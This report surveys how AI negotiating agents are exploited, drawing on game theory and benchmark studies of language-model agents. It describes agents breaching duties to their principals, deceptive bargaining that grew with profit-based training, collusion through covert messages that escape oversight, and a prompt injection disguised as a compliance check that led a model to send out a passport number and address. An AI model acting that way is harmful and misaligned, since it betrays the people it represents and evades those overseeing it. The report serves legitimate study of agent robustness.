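# How cooperative AI agents can be exploited in negotiation, resource sharing and tool use

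## What cooperation and exploitation mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal. A language model is a system that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. People and firms have begun to let agents negotiate prices, share limited resources and order services for them, and the counterpart is often another party's agent. An agent is exploitable to the extent that its counterpart can gain at its expense by learning how it behaves and adapting to that.

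Suppose an agent is buying a camera that lists at $500. Its owner wants the lowest possible price and has set a ceiling of $600. The selling agent asks what the budget is, the buying agent answers truthfully, and the seller quotes $600. The buying agent pays because the quote is within its ceiling. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, saw similar deals when language models traded real products in simulation. The prompt told buyers not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many revealed it as soon as the seller asked. Sellers then based their offers on that number, even when it was above the list price, and buyers accepted without objecting. The stronger models (DeepSeek's two, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) never paid more than list, so this crude form of overpaying looks like a weakness of older and smaller models.

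*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measures how much an agent loses by disclosing its limit. The benchmark replaces the other side with a script that offers exactly the agent's limit once the agent states it, then refuses to move. A hand-written agent that bargained carefully kept on average 70% of the gain within its reach, but it kept none when given one added sentence that stated its limit. Language models made the same mistake unprompted. In one episode, an internet provider's billing desk had offered a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165 but added that anything under $145 would lead to a formal complaint, and the deal closed at $145.

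### Agents, principals and tools

In these cases, the person behind the agent loses. Lawyers call that person or firm the *principal*, and Liu draws on American agency law to list what an agent owes its principal: loyalty, obedience to the limits of its authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Agents already act for people outside simulations. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and let its Claude models trade their belongings for them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without checking in with anyone.

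Agents act on the world through *tool calls*, which are structured requests to a program or another agent. The calling agent then acts on the reply. For example, a buying agent might send a product number to a shop's stock service and get back a price and a delivery date. If the shop runs that service, the reply comes from a counterpart too, although it looks like data.

### Dilemmas and best responses

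Game theory supplies most of the vocabulary for what can go wrong. Suppose two agents fetch records every day from a public database that slows down under load. If both send requests at a moderate rate, each finishes in 60 minutes. If one floods the database while the other stays moderate, the flooder finishes in 40 minutes and the other in 120. If both flood it, both need 90. This is a *social dilemma*: each side gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. (The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known case, has the same structure.)

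An agent practises *unconditional cooperation* if it keeps to the moderate rate whatever the other agent did the day before. It practises *conditional cooperation* if it keeps to the moderate rate while the other agent does, but floods once the other floods. A *best response* is the policy that gives a player the highest payoff against the other players' fixed policies. Against an unconditional cooperator, the best response is to flood every day. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no player gains by changing only its own policy. On any single day, the equilibrium is for both agents to flood, because an agent that returned to the moderate rate alone would need 120 minutes instead of 90.

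*Exploitability* is how much a counterpart can gain, or make the target lose, by adapting to the target's policy. Against an unconditional cooperator, the flooder saves 20 minutes a day and makes the cooperator lose 60, so researchers have to state which of the two they are measuring. An agent with low exploitability can still do poorly. An agent that always floods never needs more than 90 minutes, whatever its counterpart does, but two such agents each waste half an hour a day.

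### Bargains

Both sides in a negotiation can gain from a deal, but they compete over how to divide the gain. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice. The buyer can get the same rice on the open market for $2.00, and the seller can sell it there for $1.00. These are their *outside options*, what each gets by refusing the deal. They determine each side's *reservation value*, the worst price at which a deal is still no worse than refusing, which is $2.00 for the buyer and $1.00 for the seller. *Surplus* is what an agent gains beyond its reservation value. At $1.50 each side has a surplus of 50 cents, and at $1.90 the seller has 90 cents and the buyer 10. The total surplus is $1.00 at any price between the two reservation values.

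An agent's outside options strongly affect the price it gets, so a poor outside option is easily mistaken for poor bargaining. MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else’s* (2026) describes a prototype in which a retailer's agent could pay up to $94 for a tent and had to keep that figure secret. In early runs, with no competitive supplier to turn to, the agent settled at $91.88 on average and paid the full $94 in 3 of 20 runs. The builders attributed this to the agent having no alternative to point to. Later, the supplier agents were in the weaker position because they had no reason ever to walk away. The buyer risked nothing by pressing them, and five identical runs all ended at the supplier's lowest acceptable price.

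A spending limit does not protect against this. In the negotiation tests of *TERMS-Bench* (2026), for instance, a buyer may accept only offers at or below its reservation value. A deal at exactly that value passes the check but leaves the buyer with zero surplus.

### Three traits under one word

People call an agent "cooperative" for choosing the cooperative move in a dilemma, for conceding in a bargain, and for believing or obeying what another agent tells it. A counterpart needs a different method to exploit each of these behaviors.

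An exploiter can defect against an agent that always cooperates, and keep defecting as long as there are no consequences. If the agent tends to concede, the exploiter can open with an extreme demand and wait. Agents in the tent prototype even bid against themselves, offering more than the other side was asking, until the builders prohibited this in the code. An exploiter can also make a false claim about costs to an agent that believes what it is told, or give an obedient agent an order that it mistakes for a legitimate one. The payoffs need not form a dilemma for either method to work.

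Liu's results suggest that an agent can have one of these weaknesses without the others. The table shows four of the 17 models he tested, chosen for this report because their results contrast. The last column is the share of tests in which a model followed an instruction that Liu planted in the counterpart's message.

| Model | Agreed to terms worse than the limit | Stated the limit | Followed a planted instruction |
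|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 6% | 32% | 5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1% | 2% | 25% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 3% | 80% | 40% |

The smallest Qwen model hardly ever revealed its limit but accepted deals beyond it. Nemotron revealed its limit in four out of five episodes but almost always held to it. Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the best overall record of the 17 models, yet it still followed a quarter of the planted instructions. Liu ran each scenario once per model, using open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with extended reasoning off or low, so the exact figures will not carry over to the strongest current systems. These limitations are less likely to explain why the models showed no common pattern of failure.

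Disclosure fits the three-way split only roughly. An agent may state its limit because somebody asked, which is compliance, but the customer's agent in the billing case stated its limit as a threat because it was trying to be firm.

The rice experiments also showed that an agent can be too credulous without conceding much. Miceli-Barone and colleagues told one of two agents the other's reservation value and left the second to guess within a range. A separate model then rated the uninformed agent's credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. As an uninformed buyer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.58, which is somewhat too trusting. It still took about 70% of the surplus, because the informed seller (the same model) drifted towards the buyer's low offers. Game theory predicts that the informed side would take most of the surplus.

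Neither experiment contains a social dilemma, so neither shows whether a model that cooperates in one is also a soft bargainer. Cecilia Elena Tilli gives some reason for caution about assuming that it is. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, she argues that current language-model agents are not very strategic, and that what looks like cooperation in a toy game may be incompetence at pursuing a goal. She would rather test for separate properties, including exploitability, which covers how easily other agents can exploit an agent and whether it protects itself or punishes exploiters.

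### Miscoordination, collusion and prompt injection

Exploitation has several neighbours. Hammond, Chan and colleagues set out a taxonomy of them in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). It has three failure modes, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the announcement of the work, defines briefly. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals, *conflict* is a failure to cooperate because goals differ, and *collusion* is cooperation that is undesirable, as when sellers fix prices. Seven risk factors can bring these about:

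- information asymmetries, where private information leads to deception or conflict
- network effects, where a small change in who is connected to whom shifts the whole system
- selection pressures, where competition and repeated retraining favour bad behaviour
- destabilising dynamics, where agents adapt to one another in feedback loops
- commitment and trust, where agents forgo gains for want of trust or use commitments maliciously
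- emergent agency, where a collection of agents acquires goals or capabilities of a new kind
- multi-agent security, which covers attacks specific to systems of many agents

Exploitation does not fit neatly inside any of the three modes, because they are defined by whether agents cooperated and whether they should have, while exploitation concerns who ended up with the gains. If the rice sells for $1.99, cooperation has succeeded by the usual test, since both sides are better off and no surplus is wasted. Conflict is the closest mode, and in a dilemma it coincides with exploitation. When one agent floods the database, for example, the two agents spend a total of 160 minutes when 120 would have been enough.

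Miscoordination benefits nobody. Two assistants miscoordinate when they book different rooms for a meeting that both owners want. The problem overlaps with exploitation when each owner would rather meet in her own building. An assistant that always gives way solves the coordination problem, but its owner does all the travelling.

When agents collude, they cooperate with each other and harm a third party. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language-model agents, notes that Hammond and colleagues treat markets as the standard setting for collusion, and that agents could coordinate through covert messages that escape simple oversight. The conditional cooperation that protects an agent from exploitation in a dilemma can also hold a cartel together, since each seller keeps its price high as long as the others do.

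In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent should treat as information, such as a web page or a message, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. The attacker may be an outsider who isn't trying to sell anything. A seller who asks an agent for its budget and then quotes that amount as the price is not using prompt injection. But a counterpart can also use injection as a bargaining tactic, and Liu tested this. One message, disguised as an automated compliance check, told AI agents to confirm the account holder's passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B sent both.

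Liu also compared injection with plainer forms of pressure, keeping the counterpart's willingness to concede the same. Injected instructions raised the share of episodes with a breach of duty by 16 percentage points, and a pretext for an unnecessary question raised it by 4. False deadlines and invented legal caps made no measurable difference. This suggests that the models' weakness was following instructions more than believing false claims. However, the breach rate would miss an agent that believed a false cap and accepted a worse deal within its limits.

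### Helpfulness to one user

Developers train assistants mainly to help the person they are talking to. With a single user, an assistant does well by answering fully and finishing the task. A counterpart in a negotiation also sends messages and asks questions, but it has different goals from the user, and an agent with the same habits will serve it too. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports how Wall Street Journal journalists talked a shop-running agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory.

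More systematic tests find a milder version of this problem. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* has agents schedule meetings and buy products for a user, and scores how much value they secure. The models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed nearly every task but often accepted poor deals. Telling them to act in the user's best interest helped, but not enough. Liu found that 48% of the agreements his models reached broke at least one duty to the principal.

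An agent can reveal a customer's private information by representing her well. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a model shop for headphones on behalf of customers with budgets from $50 to $500. Some agents were told the budget and instructed to keep it secret, while others received only a description of the customer that didn't state the budget. A second model then read the conversation with the seller and estimated the most the customer would pay. For each extra dollar of true budget, its estimate rose by a full dollar when the agent had the description, but by only 21 cents when the agent had the secret number. Agents with the description had asked the questions that such a customer would ask and weighed prices as she would, as a good representative does. Alavi and Nozari conclude that no instruction to be discreet can prevent this leak, since the agent never broke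 an instruction. They measured what a seller could infer, but not whether a seller could use it to charge a higher price.

Helpful assistants can also deceive. In the rice experiments, the informed agents of all five models misled their counterparts about their own reservation values, usually by evasion and seldom by an outright lie, but they were bad at profiting from it. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained agents on their bargaining profits, the agents won better deals and became more dishonest. Training buyer and seller together produced aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and left the pair with less in total than before.

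## Why unconditional cooperation loses in repeated games

The two agents at the public database met every day, and the one that always stayed moderate lost an hour a day to the flooder. Game theorists study such repeated encounters with the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, see what the other did, and play again. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate (R, for reward) and 1 point if both defect (P, for punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (T, for temptation) and the cooperator gets 0 (S, for sucker's payoff).

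*Tit-for-tat* is the standard example of conditional cooperation. It cooperates in the first round, then copies its counterpart's previous move. The table shows the points each row's policy earns over ten rounds against each column's policy.

| | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

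Always-cooperate scores 0 against always-defect, which scores 50. Tit-for-tat loses the first round and then defects too, so it ends with 9 points to the defector's 14. Tit-for-tat can't fall more than 5 points behind, however long the game lasts. To take another 5 points from it, the counterpart first has to cooperate in a round where tit-for-tat defects, and that cancels the earlier lead.

### When cooperation is the best response

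Tit-for-tat also gives the counterpart a reason to cooperate if later rounds matter enough. The *discount factor* δ measures how much they matter, with a point in the next round worth δ points now. It can also be the probability that there is a next round, in which case a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, as in the model in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*.

Because tit-for-tat reacts only to the last move, a counterpart looking for its best response has just three courses to compare:

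- cooperate in every round: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- defect in every round: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)
- alternate, starting with a defection: 5 + 0 + 5δ² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − δ²)

Cooperation does at least as well as constant defection when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here. It does at least as well as alternation when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3. Both conditions must hold, so the threshold is the larger value, 2/3. Alternation is harder to deter because the alternator accepts a 0 every second round to collect another 5 in the next. At δ = 0.6, for example, cooperation is worth 7.5 points, constant defection 6.5 and alternation about 7.8, so someone who compared cooperation only with constant defection would wrongly conclude that tit-for-tat was safe.

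A discount factor of 2/3 corresponds to an average of three rounds, so the requirement is modest. Against an unconditional cooperator, however, no discount factor makes cooperating the better choice, because defecting earns 5 instead of 3 in every round and never brings retaliation.

The threshold also assumes that neither player knows which round is the last. In a game of exactly ten rounds, a counterpart can cooperate with tit-for-tat nine times, defect in the tenth and score 32 instead of 30. If both players expect defection in the tenth round, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod (2000) calls the prospect of further rounds the "shadow of the future", and a marketplace can make future rounds matter more by giving agents lasting identities and reputations.

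Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, made tit-for-tat famous by running two computer tournaments of this game, both of which it won. According to the literature review in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, he identified four properties of successful strategies: they never defected first, they retaliated, they forgave a counterpart that returned to cooperation, and they were easy to understand. Tit-for-tat won the tournaments even though the best it can do in a single match is tie.

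These results depended on which other strategies were entered. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) analysed 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that performs well across diverse settings. Tit-for-tat is therefore better understood as a simple defence against always-defect than as the best way to play.

### How defectors return

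Suppose many agents meet in random pairs, and their owners gradually switch to whichever policy earns more. A rare policy *invades* if it spreads through this population.

In a population of always-cooperators, everyone earns 3 points a round. A single defector earns 5, so the owners of other agents copy it. As defectors become more common and meet each other more often, the advantage of defecting shrinks, but only from 2 points to 1. Eventually everyone defects and earns 1 point a round.

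Tit-for-tat can spread in a population of defectors if enough tit-for-tat players enter at once. Over ten rounds against a defector, it earns 9 points, one less than another defector would. Against another tit-for-tat player it earns 30, while a defector facing that player would earn 14. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more on average than defection once it makes up more than 1/17 of the population. In a small population, it can pass that threshold by chance. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives a single tit-for-tat player in a population of 100, where everyone else defects, a 1.3% chance of eventually taking over, compared with 1% for a policy with no advantage or disadvantage.

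Always-cooperate scores the same as tit-for-tat while everyone cooperates, so its share of the population can grow by chance without changing the scores. Once it makes up more than four-ninths of a population otherwise playing tit-for-tat, a new defector averages more than the residents' 30 points, and defection spreads again. More generally, none of the repeated game's many equilibria is evolutionarily stable, which *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* attributes to *neutral drift*, the spread by chance of policies that earn the same score.

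Developers who test an AI agent only against cooperative counterparts can't tell whether its cooperation is conditional, because conditional and unconditional cooperators behave identically in that setting. The test has to include a counterpart that defects.

### Extortion

A counterpart can exploit a cooperator without always defecting. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced *zero-determinant strategies*, which let one player impose a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores. An *extortion strategy* uses this relation to secure a multiple of the target's gain above the 1 point that each player gets from mutual defection.

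In one of their examples, the multiple is 3. The extortioner looks only at the last round and cooperates with the probability in the second column.

| Last round | Chance of cooperating next | Change from last move | Own gain minus 3 × target's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the target defected | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
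| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts the extortioner's last move as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. Every entry in that column is 1/26 of the entry to its right, which is why the strategy works. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives an elementary proof. Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the changes in the third column have to average zero. The fourth column then has to average zero too, so the extortioner gains three times as much as the target, whatever the target's policy.

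If the target always defects, the extortioner soon stops cooperating and both get 1 point per round. If the target always cooperates, the extortioner defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73 points, while the target averages 1.91. These are gains of 2.73 and 0.91 over mutual defection. The target can only raise its own score by raising the extortioner's three times as much. Its best response is to cooperate in every round, but that still leaves it with a quarter of the total gains.

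An agent that learns from its score can reach this position on its own. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a multiple of 5 playing a target that adjusted its policy in small steps, each of which raised the target's score. In all ten runs shown, the target ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94. A longer memory wouldn't have helped, because Press and Dyson prove that against a player who remembers only the last round, any policy with a longer memory does no better than some policy that also remembers only the last round.

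Tit-for-tat prevents the extortioner from profiting, but it also lowers the target's score. It makes the two average scores equal, and equal scores are compatible with a three-to-one split of the gains only if both gains are zero. Both players therefore average 1 point a round, which is 0.91 less for the target and 2.73 less for the extortioner than if the target had given in. Accepting that loss makes sense only if it might persuade the extortioner to change its policy. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, as they put it, "gone to lunch", refusing achieves nothing. Software can commit this way more easily than a person can, since an owner can deploy a fixed policy and stop watching.

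People often resist extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with either an extortioner or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous players, because people withheld full cooperation even though this lowered their own scores. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found the opposite in long games where participants knew their opponent was a computer. After some learning, people cooperated with the extortioner about as often as with the generous strategy, and more than half of the extortioners finished above the mutual-cooperation score. People may see less point in punishing a program, or may need time to learn that cooperating earns them more points.

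### Extortion and generosity in populations

Extortion becomes less profitable as more players adopt it. If two extortioners each demand a multiple of the other's gain, both gain nothing. In the simulations by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, extortioners persisted only in populations of up to about ten players. In larger populations they could help to displace defectors, but other strategies then replaced the extortioners. Extortioners can still profit from unconditional cooperators, however. If a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the counterpart 3, extortioners who demand three times the other's gain can coexist stably with always-cooperators, with one extortioner for every two always-cooperators.

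Extortion can also last when the players come from two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners then never play each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts that live in them, and let the symbionts adapt faster. The symbionts did better at first, but in the long run the hosts took more than 90% of the surplus because they stuck to their demands while the symbionts adjusted. By analogy, a shop's agent that never changes could profit from customers' agents if developers keep retraining each of those agents to increase its own earnings.

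*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) describes *generous* zero-determinant strategies. An extortioner takes the larger share of any gain over mutual defection, whereas a generous player takes the larger share of any loss relative to mutual cooperation. A generous player never outscores its counterpart, but two generous players earn the full 3 points from each other. Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies can replace extortioners in all but the smallest populations.

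There is a limit to how generous they can be. In a population of 100, a generous zero-determinant strategy resists every other strategy only if the counterpart loses at least 51% as much as the generous player does when cooperation falls short. In very large populations the figure approaches one half. (This result assumes that differences in score have only a weak effect on which strategies spread.)

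Freeman Dyson drew a different lesson from an earlier tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, in which the generous strategy had a high total score but won few matches, while an extortion strategy won many matches with a low total. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), he concluded that the best strategy for outcomes is the worst for evolution, meaning that he expected evolution to reward winning matches. The later population models count against this. A policy spreads when it earns more than the others on average, and outscoring its own partner matters mainly when the population is tiny. Similarly, the owner of an AI agent usually has more reason to care about how much the agent earns than about whether it beats its counterpart.

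### Mistakes and forgiveness

These calculations assume that players do what they intend and correctly observe what the other did. Real agents make mistakes. For instance, a bug might make one agent send the same request repeatedly, and its counterpart would see a flood of requests.

Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by mistake. In the next round, B copies that defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. A then defects in response, and the two keep taking turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3 until another mistake restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. If every move has the same small chance of going wrong, the players spend a quarter of a very long game in each of the four possible outcomes and average only 2.25 points per round, however rare the mistakes are.

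According to *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, always-cooperators can easily invade a population of tit-for-tat players because they don't retaliate after mistakes. Mistakes make the return of defectors more likely because they give unconditional cooperation an advantage, when it would otherwise spread only by chance.

*Generous tit-for-tat* ignores each defection with probability g. A counterpart that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3). In the next round it gets 0 instead of 3 unless the other player ignores the defection, so it loses 3(1 − g) points on average. Without discounting, the counterpart gains nothing overall as long as 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, which means that g can be at most 1/3. If g is higher, a counterpart could pass its defections off as mistakes and gain from them on average.

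At g = 1/3, a mistake leads to two retaliatory defections on average before cooperation resumes. But forgiveness also makes a player more vulnerable to a counterpart that always defects. That counterpart earns 2.33 points a round, compared with 1 against tit-for-tat, while the forgiving player's score falls from 1 to 0.67. A counterpart maximising its own score has no reason to keep defecting, since it could get 3 by cooperating. However, an agent that defects out of malice or because of a persistent fault will do this extra damage anyway. How much to forgive therefore depends on how many defections are mistakes, which the forgiving agent may be unable to tell.

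How often generous tit-for-tat forgives defections also depends on the payoffs. If an agent loses c points by cooperating and its counterpart gains b, the version that Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund describe forgives a share 1 − c/b of defections. When the agent loses 1 point and the counterpart gains 3, it forgives two thirds of defections.

Another strategy, *win-stay, lose-shift*, recovers from mistakes without random forgiveness. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After a mistake between two such players, both defect once and then cooperate again. The strategy does badly against always-defect because it cooperates every second round, averaging half a point per round while the defector averages 3. Against an unconditional cooperator, a single accidental defection leads it to keep defecting, because it repeats a move that earned 5 points.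 An unconditional cooperator can therefore lose heavily to a counterpart that nobody designed to exploit it.

### When several outcomes are fair

Many bargains, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, have no obviously cooperative move. Suppose two firms' agents must agree on one of two delivery schedules. Schedule B is worth 4 to the first firm and 1 to the second, schedule S is worth 2 to each, and both firms get nothing if the agents choose differently. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues study a game with these payoffs in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021).

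B has the larger total, 5 against 4, but S gives more to whichever firm does worse. A coin flip between them gives the firms 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their average payoffs, a criterion John Nash proposed for bargaining. Each of these principles corresponds to a *welfare function*, a rule that ranks outcomes by how good they are for the players together. Impartial welfare functions exclude some demands. If the options were worth 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, none would rank the second higher. But different impartial functions rank B and S differently. If one developer trains an agent to maximise the total and another trains an agent to help the worse-off side, the agents have a *normative disagreement*, and each may keep choosing its own schedule, leaving both with nothing.

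Stastny and colleagues tested a version of tit-for-tat for more complex games. Each agent learned a cooperative policy that maximised a given welfare function, along with a punishment policy to use when it detected a defection. Independently trained agents typically cooperated in games with one cooperative outcome, including the prisoner's dilemma. They did much worse in bargaining games if their welfare functions differed.

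In one of these games, two agents collected coins on a grid. They earned the largest total by always collecting the shared coins together, but those coins favoured one agent. A norm that also valued equality let the other agent take some coins alone. When the agents followed different fair norms, one sometimes mistook the other's behaviour for defection and punished it. On a scale from 0 (breakdown) to 1 (the best result under either norm), one mismatched pair scored 0.12. When the two agents swapped norms, they scored 0.92, so the harm depended on which agent held which norm.

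The remedy was to let an agent accept a set of norms. This flexible agent checks whether its counterpart is following a different acceptable norm. If so, it picks a norm again at random from its set. It punishes only real defection. In the pair that scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the other flexible instead raised it to 0.91.

However, a stubborn counterpart can exploit a flexible agent. If the first firm's agent accepts either schedule and the second firm's agent accepts only S, they settle on S, and the first firm gets 2 when it might have had 4. If instead the second firm's agent is flexible and the first firm's agent accepts only B, the second firm gets 1. Retaliating against defectors doesn't protect the flexible agent, because the stubborn agent has followed a defensible norm throughout.

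Stastny and colleagues argue that better policies can't remove this trade-off. Suppose each side insists on the norm it prefers, and both norms are equilibria. If the second firm follows S, the first can't get more by insisting on B than the 2 points it gets under S, because otherwise it would gain by abandoning S, and S wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second firm can't get more by insisting on S than the 1 point it would have had from B. So against a counterpart that won't move, insisting never beats giving in, and it can do far worse, as when both sides get nothing. But a policy that reliably gives in is no longer part of an equilibrium, because its counterpart now gains by being stubborn.

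As a compromise, an agent can choose its preferred norm more often when it chooses again. This makes it harder to exploit but more likely to miss a deal with a counterpart that prefers a different norm. In the experiments, each agent knew the other's payoffs. When payoffs are private, a counterpart can misstate them to make a demand for a larger share look as if it were based on a principle of fairness.

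## Language-model agents in dilemmas and resource division

Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat have written rules, but a language model has no written strategy, so researchers infer one from its moves. Early results made the models look unusually nice. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello titled a 2024 paper on the prisoner's dilemma *Nicer than humans*, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from the same year, cooperated in 95 of 100 one-shot games in a later test. Models now differ too much for that generalisation, so unconditional cooperation can't be assumed to be the main danger for anyone who sends an agent to deal with strangers. Even a model that nearly always defects can lose to a counterpart that lies to it.

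### Reasoning and cooperation

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that answer directly with models from the same developer that reason step by step before answering. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them all to the other, who receives double. The prompt described trust and future interaction as uncertain. The table shows how many of 100 answers were cooperative.

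| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95 | o1: 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100 | The same, with extended thinking: 96 |

Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning in GPT-4o alone, because two models from one developer can differ in more than reasoning. In their four-player *public goods game*, each player keeps 100 points or contributes them. The game doubles the contributions and splits them equally among all four players, so a contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered at once, but in 33% when it had to write out 15 steps first.

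Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning. Defecting isn't a mistake in a one-shot game, but its harm appears when the game repeats. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less over the rounds, and in groups with two of each model, cooperation ended below 50%. GPT-4o had looked like an unconditional cooperator in the one-shot games because there were no earlier rounds to react to.

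Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave their agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds and received 20 tokens each round. The game multiplied all contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so in a group of seven, a contributor got back about 0.23 of each token it gave. In every round, agents could also join a group whose members rewarded or punished one another. A reward moved one token from the giver to the receiver. A punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

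Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens per round on average and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. In 69% of cases, o1-mini gave a quarter of its tokens or less, which none of the four non-reasoning models ever did. Other reasoning models fell in between. OpenAI's o3-mini tended to give about half its tokens whatever happened when it ran at low or medium reasoning effort. (The high-effort version and o1-preview had only one run each, so their results count for less.)

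The cooperative models were reluctant to punish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their design on a human experiment in which people punished 1.66 times for every reward. The non-reasoning models punished at most half as often as they rewarded, and GPT-4o's ratio of punishments to rewards was 0.00. A free-rider in such a group risks little beyond missing some rewards. GPT-4o's groups still earned the most of any model, because no agent in them free-rode and punishment would only have destroyed tokens.

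### Cooperation rates in 2026

GPT-4o and o1 are now several generations old. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers, many of them newer. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Across successive versions of OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5%, while across Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Upgrading an agent to a newer model may therefore greatly change how much it cooperates and how easily others can exploit it.

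An agent's average cooperation rate is weak evidence of whether others can exploit it. Tit-for-tat cooperates in every round with a cooperator but in only the first of ten rounds with a constant defector, so its average depends on whom it meets. Affonso therefore also measured how often each model cooperated in the round after its counterpart cooperated and in the round after its counterpart defected.

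| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The most cooperative model in the study is thus a conditional cooperator. These rates pool several kinds of game. If they held in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a counterpart that always defected would score about 15.6 points and Opus 4.6 would score 8.6. The same counterpart would score 14 against tit-for-tat, which would score 9. LLaMA 3.3 70B is easier to exploit in principle, because it cooperated more often with counterparts that had just defected.

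Some conditional cooperators are vulnerable in the last round. Although the models knew the game would last ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the tenth 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. If two such agents had cooperated with each other through round nine, Gemini would gain 2 points by defecting in round ten whenever Claude cooperated, and Claude would lose 3.

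Affonso's comparison has a flaw that affects the newest models most. Frontier models played each scripted opponent only once per game and never played another language model, while 16 mostly cheaper models also played one another, so the overall averages are based on different sets of opponents. This matters less for the conditional rates, and it cannot explain why GPT-5 Nano defected after 98% of its counterparts' cooperative moves.

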